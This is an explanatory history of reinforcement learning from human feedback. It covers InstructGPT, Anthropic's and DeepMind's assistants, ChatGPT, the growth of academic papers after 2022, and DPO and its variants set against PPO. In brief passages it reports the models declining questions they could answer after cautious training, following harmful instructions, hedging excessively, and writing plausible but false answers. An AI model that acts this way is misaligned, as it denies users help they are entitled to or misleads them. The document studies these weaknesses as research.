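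Most of the judges had also supplied training data, which might have favoured InstructGPT, so the researchers hired other labelers who had supplied none. These labelers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data, but those customers had written them for InstructGPT. The researchers therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and got similar results.

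InstructGPT also made things up less often. On tasks that required it to use only the information in the prompt, it added invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, but no less without that request. When the researchers asked for toxic text, it produced much more than GPT-3. They found no reduction in social bias.

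Many of these weaknesses came from what the labelers had rewarded. During training they prioritized helping the user, even when a request might be harmful, and the model generally followed harmful instructions. The researchers had told labelers to value humility about uncertain claims, which may be why InstructGPT hedged so much. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. It also tended to accept false premises, and it offered several theories when asked why people should eat socks after meditating.

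### Benchmark losses and computing costs

RLHF made GPT-3 worse at some of the tasks researchers used to test language models. After the usual training with PPO, scores fell on SQuAD and DROP, which test answering questions about a passage; on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage; and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax. They worried that if it was large, companies would use more capable models that were worse at doing what people intended.

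Their remedy was to keep practising next-word prediction during reinforcement learning. The new objective was

average of [r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))] + γ · average of log π(t)

The first part is the reward with its KL penalty, as before. In the second part, t is a passage from the kind of text GPT-3 originally trained on, and π(t) is the probability the policy gives it. The weight γ sets how much the second part counts. If γ is zero, the formula is ordinary RLHF.

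Adding the second part reduced the drops in score on every test, and the new model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It still did worse than GPT-3 on DROP, translation and a later version of SQuAD. Labelers liked its answers about as much as those of the version without the extra training. Raising the KL penalty instead worked less well because it greatly reduced the reward and never fully recovered the scores on the two question-answering tests.

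Training InstructGPT took much less computing than training GPT-3. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion operations a second for a day. For the largest InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of GPT-3's total. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the whole project, including labelling and experimental runs, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

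For the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted, human feedback had improved the model more than making it 100 times larger. OpenAI's researchers therefore argued that investing in alignment was, at the time, more cost-effective than training larger models. Smaller models are also cheaper to run.

OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for customers on January 27, 2022, announcing the change in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). By then, InstructGPT already handled about half of the API's traffic, according to VentureBeat. Jan Leike, who had moved from DeepMind to help lead OpenAI's alignment work, told Fortune (2022) that reviewers and early customers much preferred InstructGPT, even though it scored slightly lower on some academic benchmarks.

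From these accounts, it is fairly easy to see why OpenAI kept investing. A safety team wanted to test its method on the strongest models available, and customers liked the results, which cost little extra to produce. But the accounts come from the researchers, and the people who set OpenAI's budgets may have weighed these reasons differently.

Some of the instruction-following models that OpenAI sold did not use reinforcement learning. In November 2022, the labelling company Scale AI explained in a post quoted by VentureBeat that text-davinci-002 had learned by imitating human-written answers and highly scored model outputs. Its successor, text-davinci-003, used reinforcement learning from human feedback and came out in the same week as ChatGPT. Some of the improvement that customers noticed before then therefore came from supervised fine-tuning, which used human scores only to choose some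 of the examples.

### Anthropic and DeepMind in 2022

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, also trained assistants this way and published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* in April 2022. Contractors talked with the model and chose between two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful reply in ordinary conversations, but in others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which trained the reward model to give such replies low scores. Anthropic retrained its models about once a week on new comparisons.

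DeepMind worked first on factual answers. Its GopherCite system, from March 2022, supported each answer with a quotation from a web page so people could check it more easily. In September it published Sparrow, a chat assistant that could search the web. People compared Sparrow's replies and tried to make it break specific rules, such as a rule against claiming to be human. DeepMind trained one reward model on people's general preferences and another to detect broken rules, which made it clearer why a reply had scored badly.

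Anthropic had the closest connection to the 2017 project. Amodei and Brown, who had both worked on it at OpenAI, co-wrote Anthropic's paper. Three of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper were at DeepMind, but none of the six co-wrote DeepMind's GopherCite or Sparrow papers. Those teams' link to OpenAI was Geoffrey Irving, who had co-written the 2019 paper with Ziegler before joining DeepMind. Christiano and Leike co-wrote OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, though Christiano had left the company by the time it appeared.

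All three laboratories therefore adopted RLHF with people who already knew the method and one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence that RLHF was the obvious choice than independent decisions would have been.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI was developing a stronger model, GPT-4, when it decided to release a chat assistant. According to an account of the launch on the website techyes (2024), the team considered a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, but John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder and lead author of the 2017 PPO paper, argued for keeping the assistant general. Some people wanted to wait for GPT-4. The team saw chatbots as a neglected area with no successful precedents, and Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, its language model for science, after it generated false research.

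OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free research preview. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods apart from slight differences in data collection. The underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series and had finished its original training early that year.

ChatGPT's training differed from InstructGPT's mainly in that the new data consisted of conversations. For supervised fine-tuning, human trainers wrote dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and could use suggestions from a model when writing the assistant's replies. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data to the same format and added it. For the reward model, the company took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked a message the chatbot had written, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. It then trained the chatbot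 with PPO and repeated the process several times.

The post left out most of the kinds of numbers that Ouyang and colleagues had published for InstructGPT. OpenAI didn't disclose how many parameters the model had, how many conversations or rankings it had collected, how many people had produced them, or how much computing it had used. It compared ChatGPT with InstructGPT through examples rather than systematically. One example was a question about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506.

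OpenAI was more open about ChatGPT's weaknesses. The model was often too wordy, which the company attributed partly to trainers preferring longer answers that looked more comprehensive and partly to over-optimization, citing Stiennon and colleagues. It also wrote plausible but false answers. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer.

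OpenAI also saw a problem with imitation itself. The best answer depends on what the model has learned, but people write demonstrations from their own knowledge. Training a model to copy correct answers it has no basis for may also teach it to make other unsupported claims.

By some estimates, ChatGPT had 100 million users in January 2023, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). This surprised people who knew how similar it was to what OpenAI already sold. In an interview that the newsletter vaxxfacts reposted, Leike said that ChatGPT wasn't fundamentally more capable than earlier models, and that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. He thought the progress was that ChatGPT was more helpful, closer to what people wanted, and easy to use through chat. Ryan Lowe, who had worked on InstructGPT, similarly said in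 the interview with Arize that the underlying model became popular only once people could use it for free and as an assistant.

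## How large was the academic wave, and when did it begin?

No one seems to have published a yearly count of RLHF papers. The closest available count, of papers on language models and human feedback, implies about 70 in the five years to the end of 2022 and about 180 in the first eight months of 2023. By March 2023, *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) described the method as "gaining rapid traction". The rise was therefore visible within four months of ChatGPT's release, but the counts don't show whether it started before the release.

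### A small field until 2022

Academics followed up on the 2017 paper, mostly with simulated robots and games. In 2019 a group mainly at the University of Texas at Austin published T-REX, which learned a reward from a set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Because the ranking showed what made one attempt better than another, the agent could often outperform the best demonstration. PEBBLE, published in 2021 by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, was designed to reduce the time people spent judging clips. Its agent first explored without human feedback, so that the earliest clips people saw were varied enough to be worth comparing. Whenever the reward model changed, PEBBLE also rescored the agent's stored experience so that the agent could keep learning from it.

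A few groups worked on dialogue. In 2019 researchers mainly at MIT used a KL penalty while training chatbots on signs of approval in users' messages, such as positive sentiment. Kaufmann and colleagues also cite theoretical work, including a 2022 NeurIPS paper by Kong and Yang on learning a reward with provably little feedback.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of feedback types, gives some sense of how slowly the older literature grew. It classifies more than two dozen examples from 1996 to 2016, including voice commands, numerical rewards and preferences between actions, with no more than four from any one year. The examples were chosen to illustrate different kinds of feedback, so they are only a sample of the field.

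*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) gives a larger count. It grouped papers by their citations to one another and found eight relevant clusters containing 15,197 papers. Of these, 6,154 were in clusters on robustness (making systems fail less often) and 5,004 in clusters on interpretability (understanding how models work), which leaves 4,039 for reward learning. Reward learning here covers any method in which a system learns what its objective should be, so it is broader than RLHF and also includes inferring a goal from demonstrations.

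Toner and Acharya dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40% of sampled papers looked relevant, so the reward learning clusters they kept probably held between 1,600 and 4,000 papers on the subject. One cluster on adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail, held 4,406 papers, nearly all of them relevant. Reward learning was probably the smaller subject, though they warned that some of its papers might be in the clusters they left out on ordinary deep reinforcement learning.

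Interest in alignment was already growing quickly among academics and others before ChatGPT. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) counted articles on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, and on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site. The yearly total rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. These figures include forum posts and cover many subjects besides human feedback, so they are weak evidence about RLHF research itself.

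### Language-model papers in 2023

The best evidence on the wave comes from *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started with all 418,000 computer science and statistics papers posted to arXiv between January 2018 and September 7, 2023, and kept the 16,979 whose title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "BERT" or "ChatGPT". One of them checked a random sample of 169 of these and judged 153 definitely relevant and one irrelevant.

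To find topics, the researchers converted each abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning and sorted the abstracts into 40 groups by similarity. GPT-4 suggested a name for each group, and the researchers read samples and edited the names. The group closest to RLHF, "Human Feedback & Interaction", was the third fastest-growing of the 40.

| Topic | Papers, 2018–2023 | Share of language-model papers, 2018–2022 | Share in 2023 |
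|---|---|---|---|
| Applications of ChatGPT and similar models | 560 | 0.9% | 7.2% |
| Software, planning and robotics | 321 | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Human feedback and interaction | 247 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Societal implications | 299 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| Reasoning and chain of thought | 626 | 1.9% | 6.6% |
| Biases and harms | 448 | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| BERT and embeddings | 955 | 7.7% | 2.2% |

Other figures in the study imply that about 6,400 of the papers date from 2023 and about 10,500 from earlier. Combining these counts with the shares above gives the estimates of 180 papers on human feedback from 2023 and 70 from earlier. The monthly rate of papers on human feedback rose from slightly more than one to about 22, a 19-fold increase, while language-model research as a whole grew about 4.5-fold on the same measure.

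It was still less than 3% of that field. Papers applying ChatGPT and similar models were more than twice as common, and so were papers on reasoning. RLHF is one of the busiest topics in machine learning only if you include papers that used or discussed it but were mainly about something else.

The topic is an imperfect measure of RLHF research. It includes some research on how people interact with language systems, which may not involve reinforcement learning. It could easily miss papers that used RLHF to improve dialogue or summaries, because each paper belongs to only one topic. It also excludes work on robots and games unless the title or abstract mentions language models.

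The figures are less useful for dating the rise, because Movva and colleagues combined the five years before 2023. The published shares would be the same whether 50 of the 70 earlier papers appeared in the second half of 2022, after the InstructGPT paper, or all 70 were spread evenly over the five years. In the first case, the rate would already have been about eight a month before most academics had heard of ChatGPT. In the second, the increase in 2023 would look much more like a response to ChatGPT.

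### Who wrote the papers

Many of the people writing about language models in 2023 were new to the subject. Half of the first authors had never co-written a paper in natural language processing (NLP), the study of language with computers, compared with 41% in 2022. Among last authors, who are often the heads of research groups, the share rose from 29% to 39%. The newcomers therefore included senior researchers changing subject as well as students starting out.

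About 57% of the new first authors had published in another field. Roughly half of the newcomers' earlier papers were in computer vision or machine learning, but they had also published more than experienced authors in software engineering, robotics and security. Many brought language models back to those fields. NLP was the main category for 39% of the newcomers' language-model papers, compared with 66% for experienced authors. These figures cover all language-model papers, so the mix of authors may have been different for papers on human feedback.

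Newcomers last made up such a large share in 2018, when BERT and ELMo appeared. Both were language models that researchers could download, and neither came with a popular consumer product. A large influx can therefore happen without a commercial success like ChatGPT's, although that success may still have caused the one in 2023.

Universities produced most of the growth. Papers with a university affiliation outnumbered those with a company affiliation by 2.3 to 1 before 2023 and by 3.3 to 1 in 2023. The combined share of papers from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta fell from 19.3% to 13.0%. Movva and colleagues suggest that the companies may have cut back on basic research or become more secretive as competition increased. They identified affiliations from email addresses and counted only institutions with at least ten papers, so they missed many small companies.

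The companies still had a lot of influence. Of the 50 most-cited papers of 2023, 30 had an author at a company, and companies were involved in 19 of the 23 that reported a new model. OpenAI had only 21 papers in the collection, but on average they were cited more often than 90% of papers from the same three months. A few papers from one company could plausibly have affected what thousands of academics worked on, but citation counts can't separate influence from fame, because many authors cite a well-known model only to say what they tested.

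The same problem affects using citations to the 2017 paper and to InstructGPT to date the wave. After November 2022, authors had a reason to cite the InstructGPT paper whenever they mentioned ChatGPT, because OpenAI had published no paper on ChatGPT. A rise in citations would show that more people were writing about chat assistants, but not that more were working on RLHF.

The growth was also uneven across countries. The ten institutions that gained the most share were all in Asia, and their combined share of papers rose from 9.1% to 16.4%, while that of the ten most productive American universities barely changed. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, annual output of English-language articles on language models grew by 1,079% in India, 691% in China and 288% in the United States between 2019 and 2024. Most of these researchers had no connection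 with the small group of people who had spread RLHF between OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, so personal contacts can't explain much of the academic growth.

### From 2023 to 2026

Counts of conference papers cover a longer period but lag further behind researchers' decisions. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, took submissions for its 2023 meeting in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release. NeurIPS took its 2023 submissions the following May. A rise in accepted papers in 2024 may therefore reflect decisions researchers made in early 2023.

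*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted keywords in 80,814 papers accepted at five major conferences. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword. There were 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Their share of accepted papers rose from at most 4% in 2022 to about 19% in 2025.

Reinforcement learning grew more steadily, from 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, but the conferences grew almost as much, so its share only rose from 5.6% to 6.1%. Khanbayov and Kurban noticed faster growth in 2024 and 2025 and suggested that RLHF and research on reasoning might explain it, but they didn't count RLHF papers separately. An RLHF boom could have happened largely within reinforcement learning, with researchers moving from games and robots to language models. It could also have happened partly outside the field, in papers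 on methods such as DPO, which uses no reinforcement learning.

The most direct evidence on how many papers mentioned RLHF by name comes from *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to label 13,388 papers that users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, had selected since May 2023. In mid-2024, about a quarter of the reinforcement learning papers mentioned RLHF. By early 2025, that share had fallen sharply, and about 65% mentioned GRPO, a newer training algorithm that researchers often used on problems with checkable answers. DPO also became less common among papers on language models.

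This sample has two serious weaknesses as a measure of the wave. It starts six months after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show the beginning. It also contains only the 2–3% of arXiv papers that attracted attention on a site popular with people who build models, who may move between topics faster than academics in general. Du and colleagues found that the typical topic lost half its peak share within a month. But when the whole field is growing, the number of papers on a topic can rise even as its share falls.

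Outside that audience, RLHF was still spreading. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) cites 2026 papers on human feedback in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* and *Operations Research*. Statistics and operations research journals often take years to publish a paper, so some of this work probably began when RLHF was near its peak at the machine learning conferences.

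*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The share about AI safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or from about 35 papers to about 1,300. This category is broad, including work on alignment, interpretability and protection against misuse. Each paper could have only one main class, so an RLHF paper concerned with better performance might not count as safety research. The data therefore show that academics took up subjects close to RLHF, but not how much of the increase came from RLHF papers.

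Raw paper counts from these years also need some caution. In *Does GenAI Rewrite How We Write?*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints and concluded that language models had sped up the submission and revision of papers. Chat assistants therefore helped produce some of the papers later counted as evidence of interest in them. A topic's share of all papers is less affected than its total, because faster writing also increases the number of papers on other topics.

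### How much was a change of name?

Some of the apparent growth came from researchers adopting the term RLHF for what they already studied. Theorists had long worked on dueling bandits, a problem in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options, learns only which one won, and tries to find the best option while rarely picking bad ones. Others asked similar questions about preference-based reinforcement learning. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), a paper on how many comparisons an algorithm needs, cites both lines of work.

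The older vocabulary also stayed in use. A 2023 workshop on the subject at the ICML conference was titled "The Many Facets of Preference-Based Learning". Some of its papers probably belonged to the wave, but a search for "RLHF" in titles would have missed the workshop. A yearly count of the term would start near zero around 2021, when the name was just coming into use, and would make the field look much newer than it was.

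Renaming can't explain most of the increase that Movva and colleagues found, though. They grouped abstracts by meaning, so replacing "preference-based" with "RLHF" should have made little difference to a paper's topic. Most of the older work was about robots, games or abstract decision problems, and their collection left it out unless it mentioned a language model. If a robotics researcher started training language models in 2023, the resulting papers would count as new work, and rightly so, because the researcher had changed subjects. Grouping papers by their citations, as Toner and Acharya did, would be a better test, since papers can keep citing the same earlier work after the name changes, but their data stop before ChatGPT.

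### What each explanation predicts

If academics took up RLHF because of demonstrated results, the rise in papers should have begun before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. OpenAI published its summarization results in September 2020 and the InstructGPT paper in March 2022, and a project often takes six months to a year, so RLHF papers should have been increasing noticeably by late 2022. If free datasets, models and software mattered most, papers should have increased after each useful release and relied heavily on the released material. If commercial success was the main cause, the rise should have started in the months after ChatGPT's release, even among people who had no new tools.

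| Explanation | When papers should rise | What they should study | Who should move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated results | From 2021 or 2022, before ChatGPT | The published method, its weaknesses and similar tasks | Specialists in language and reinforcement learning who read the papers |
| Open datasets, models and software | Soon after each major release | Whatever the free materials make cheap, such as training small models on existing comparisons | Groups with little money and few graphics processors |
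| Commercial success | From early 2023 | Chat assistants, including their uses and faults | Newcomers from many fields, along with funders and students |

The predictions overlap. ChatGPT was a commercial success and also a demonstration anyone could try, which some researchers may have found more convincing than the tables in the InstructGPT paper. Companies and universities also had more reason to release free models once chat assistants were popular. Commercial success could therefore have caused part of the rise by encouraging the release of open tools, and a researcher who started after downloading one would fit both explanations.

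The explanations are even harder to separate because most of the main events happened within about nine months. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Meta's LLaMA models reached researchers in February 2023, followed by GPT-4 in March, a free collection of human-rated conversations called OpenAssistant in April, the DPO paper in May and Llama 2 in July. Movva and colleagues' 2023 data runs from January to early September, so their single figure for that year covers nearly all of these events.

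Monthly counts would help. Qi and colleagues looked for changes in the total number of preprints with a standard method called an interrupted time series. In a simplified form, it could test for a break in RLHF papers after ChatGPT:

papers in month t = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t × D)

D is 0 up to November 2022 and 1 afterwards. The number b is the monthly growth before the break, and d is the change in that growth. If b were 1 and d were 2, the monthly total would have risen by one paper each month before ChatGPT and by three afterwards. A large b with a small d would favour the explanation based on earlier results. But a large d would not separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of LLaMA, which came less than three months later, because papers take different lengths of time to write.

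Which researchers moved to RLHF, and which topics they chose, may be better evidence of why the wave happened than its dates. A robotics group that used comparisons to train a walking robot gained little from LLaMA, and a theorist proving how many comparisons an algorithm needs doesn't need graphics processors. If both kinds of researcher turned to RLHF in 2023 at the same rate as groups fine-tuning chat models, free tools can't have been the main reason.

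## What did academic researchers add to the method?

The academic contribution to RLHF that developers use most is direct preference optimization (DPO), which removes the need for reinforcement learning. A group at Stanford published it in May 2023, and it made training on comparisons almost as simple as training on example answers. Other researchers tested DPO against PPO, worked out when learning from comparisons gives a good policy, and asked whose preferences a reward model represents. Developers soon adopted DPO, but they seem to have adopted much less of the theory or the work on disagreement between people.

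### How DPO works

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the exact solution to OpenAI's KL-penalised objective, which in symbols is:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to prompt x add up to 1. To check that no other policy does better, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes the average of

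β · log Z(x) − β · log(π(y|x) / π*(y|x))

The first term is the same for every policy. The second averages to β times the KL divergence between π and π*, which is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, so every policy other than π* gets a lower total.

Earlier researchers had already derived this formula, but Z(x) is impractical to compute. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead:

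r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The first logarithm is the same log-ratio that the KL penalty uses. So anyone who has the ideal policy can work out the reward from its probabilities, except for the term with Z.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. Multiplying each probability by e^r gives 0.54 and 0.80, which sum to a Z of 1.34, so the ideal policy gives A a probability of 0.40 and B 0.60. The log-ratios of the ideal policy's probabilities to the reference model's are 0.70 for A and −0.30 for B. Both are 0.30 below the rewards, because log Z is 0.30, but the gap between them is still 1.

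The Bradley-Terry formula needs only that gap. Z depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. That leaves a loss containing only the policy and the reference model:

loss = −log sigmoid(β · log-ratio(preferred) − β · log-ratio(rejected))

This is the reward model's loss with β times the log-ratio in place of the score. Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred answer's log-ratio is +2, and the rejected answer's is −3. The preferred answer is then about seven times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. Sigmoid(0.5) is 0.62, so the model predicts that a labeler would choose the preferred answer 62% of the time, and the loss is 0.47.

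Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The size of the step depends on the probability the model gave to the wrong choice, which is 0.38 here. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model could start producing nonsense.

DPO needs only two of PPO's four models, the policy and the reference model. It updates only the policy, which doesn't have to generate any text during training.

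DPO's first results were good but limited. The largest model tested had six billion parameters. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People who compared the two methods' summaries directly chose DPO's 58% of the time. For dialogue, the public PPO model the researchers tried did no better than its base model, so they compared DPO with generating 128 answers and keeping the one a reward model scored highest, and DPO did about as well.

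### IPO, KTO and SimPO

DPO can push too hard when labelers all agree. If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry formula matches their choices perfectly only when the gap is infinite, so training keeps widening it and the KL penalty loses its effect. Identity preference optimization (IPO), which researchers at Google DeepMind proposed, gives the gap a target instead. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes the reasoning, and the loss is

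loss = (log-ratio(preferred) − log-ratio(rejected) − 1/(2τ))²

The weight τ has a similar role to β. When τ is 0.1, the target gap is 5, the same as the gap in the example above, so IPO's loss is zero and training doesn't change the gap. DPO's loss is still 0.47, so training with DPO would keep widening it. If the gap grew to 50, DPO's loss would be under 0.01, but IPO's would be 2,025, and training with IPO would shrink the gap again.

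Training toward a fixed target can also stop too early. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's loss can be zero while the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. If the rejected answer starts out about 3,000 times as likely as the preferred one, reaching a target gap of 5 still leaves it about 20 times as likely.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) doesn't need pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, argued that it is cheaper and faster to collect a simple mark of good or bad for each answer. They based their loss on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. For a good answer, training tries to increase

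value = sigmoid(β · (log-ratio − z))

For a bad answer, it tries to increase sigmoid(β · (z − log-ratio)). The reference point z is an estimate of how far the policy has drifted from the reference model overall. If z is 0 and β is 0.1, a good answer with a log-ratio of 2 has a value of 0.55. If z rises to 2, the value falls to 0.50. A general drift that raises the log-ratios of good answers along with all the others therefore doesn't increase their value, so the policy has to learn what distinguishes the good answers.

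Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison into one good and one bad example, discarding the information about which answers were paired. KTO still matched or beat DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one test, replacing DPO with KTO raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 40.0% to 53.5%. One possible reason is that KTO largely ignores examples that are very hard to fit, which are often mislabelled. The researchers acknowledged that it might also ignore examples that are hard but correct.

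Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, noticed that DPO trains on log-ratios between the model and a reference model, but the model generates its answers without the reference model. After DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO removes the reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by β. It also requires the preferred answer to score higher than the rejected one by a margin γ.

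Suppose the preferred answer has 100 tokens and a total log-probability of −120, and the rejected one has 50 tokens and a total of −75. The rejected answer has the higher total, but only because it is shorter. The averages per token are −1.2 and −1.5. Multiplying them by a β of 2 gives scores of −2.4 and −3.0, so the preferred answer leads by 0.6. If the margin γ is 0.5, the lead exceeds it by 0.1. Models trained with SimPO but without the averaging produced long, repetitive answers.

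Meng and colleagues tuned the settings of each method and compared them on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against its own. These win rates include a correction for length:

| Method | Training example | Reference model | Mistral 7B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | None | None | 8.4% | 26.0% |
| DPO | Pair of answers | Yes | 15.1% | 40.3% |
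| IPO | Pair of answers | Yes | 11.8% | 35.6% |
| KTO | One answer, good or bad | Yes | 13.1% | 33.1% |
| SimPO | Pair of answers | No | 21.5% | 44.7% |

KTO did worse than DPO here, though its inventors had found that it did as well or better. The inventors of DPO, KTO and SimPO each reported that their own method came out ahead. They used different models, data and tests, and a team usually knows best how to tune its own method, so these rankings are weak evidence. Meng and colleagues themselves found that once they had tuned DPO properly, many of its variants had no advantage over it.

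### DPO against PPO

By early 2024, DPO was producing many of the best results on academic benchmarks, although ChatGPT and Claude had used PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) suspected that academics were running PPO badly. They trained a 34-billion-parameter model on programming problems, rewarding programs that passed a set of tests. The model could solve 38.6% of the introductory problems in five attempts before this training, but only 18.0% after training with an ordinary PPO setup.

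The researchers raised the score to 44.4% by making three changes. They rescaled PPO's estimates of how much better each answer was than expected, used much larger batches, and slowly updated the reference model toward the policy. Whether PPO did better than another method could therefore depend on details that many papers barely discussed.

Xu and colleagues also argued that a policy can minimize DPO's loss while mostly giving answers that are missing from the comparisons. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never gives answer C, and the only comparison says that A beats B. DPO's loss is as low as possible whenever B has a probability of zero, so a policy that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time minimizes it. Under PPO, the KL penalty for giving C would be infinite. A real language model gives almost every answer some probability, and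 the example doesn't show that training would find the bad policy. But in a small simulation, DPO raised the probability of an answer missing from the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23.

On Anthropic's public comparisons of assistant replies, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. The largest gap was on difficult competition programming, where the model solved 22.4% of problems after PPO, 15.2% after supervised fine-tuning alone, and none after DPO. The DPO model often wrote meaningless code, so that run had failed. PPO also had an advantage because it learned from programs the model had just written, while DPO used a fixed set of correct and incorrect ones. The programming result is weaker evidence about learning from human judgements, because a computer supplied the feedback.

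Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tested two existing algorithms rather than promoting a new one. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO and with PPO on five sets of comparisons, using at most 60,908 from each set, and averaged the scores across several kinds of skill. The model scored 56.8 before this training.

| Comparisons | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
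| StackExchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena users, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's contractors | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar, made by language models | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback, made by language models | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO did better than DPO on all five datasets, but only by 0.7 points on average. The choice of data mattered far more, as each algorithm's score varied by 6.3 points across the datasets. On average, PPO led by 2.9 points on coding and 1.3 on reasoning, while DPO led by 2.5 on truthfulness. PPO also led by 2.3 points on safety, but nearly all of that lead came from the Chatbot Arena data. On the other four datasets, the algorithms' safety scores were within a point of each other.

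PPO may also be more complicated than the task requires. *Back to Basics*, by researchers at Cohere, tested a simpler method called RLOO, which samples several answers to a prompt from the policy and compares each answer's reward with the average of the others. If four answers earn 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the first is 0.6 above the average of the rest, so training makes it more likely. RLOO therefore doesn't need PPO's value model. On summaries of Reddit posts, RLOO beat human-written summaries in about 78% of comparisons, and PPO did so in about 68%. The difference may partly reflect how well the researchers tuned PPO, as Xu and colleagues' experiments suggest.

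Ethayarajh and colleagues went further and replaced the learned reward with +1 for preferred answers and −1 for rejected ones. They trained on a fixed dataset with a simplified version of PPO. Their method did as well as DPO on six of the seven models they tried, but fell well behind on the largest, which had 30 billion parameters.

### The question in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly turned to whether the comparisons should come from the current policy. DPO normally trains on a fixed set of answers, which resemble the policy's own answers less and less as training continues. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual remedy, online DPO. The current policy writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and DPO trains on the best and worst before the cycle repeats. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places such methods between ordinary DPO and full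 reinforcement learning. They again require a reward model and text generation during training, but not a value model.

It isn't clear that fresh answers explain why online methods do better. These methods also add a separate reward model, and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, concluded from controlled experiments that this model is a key reason for their advantage. Zhang then trained a separate preference model on a fixed dataset and used its predicted probabilities to train the policy, which keeps some of the benefit without repeated rounds. If that finding holds up on larger models, the lack of a separate reward model, DPO's most elegant feature, is also one of its weaknesses.

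Developers still choose ordinary DPO when they have limited computing power. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a Polish language model, found that PPO with a Polish reward model did not improve on DPO. *OffSeeker* (2026) used DPO to train a system that carries out research tasks, because reinforcement learning would have required many expensive live attempts. A language model scored several recorded attempts at each task, and pairing the best two with the worst two produced about 21,000 comparisons.

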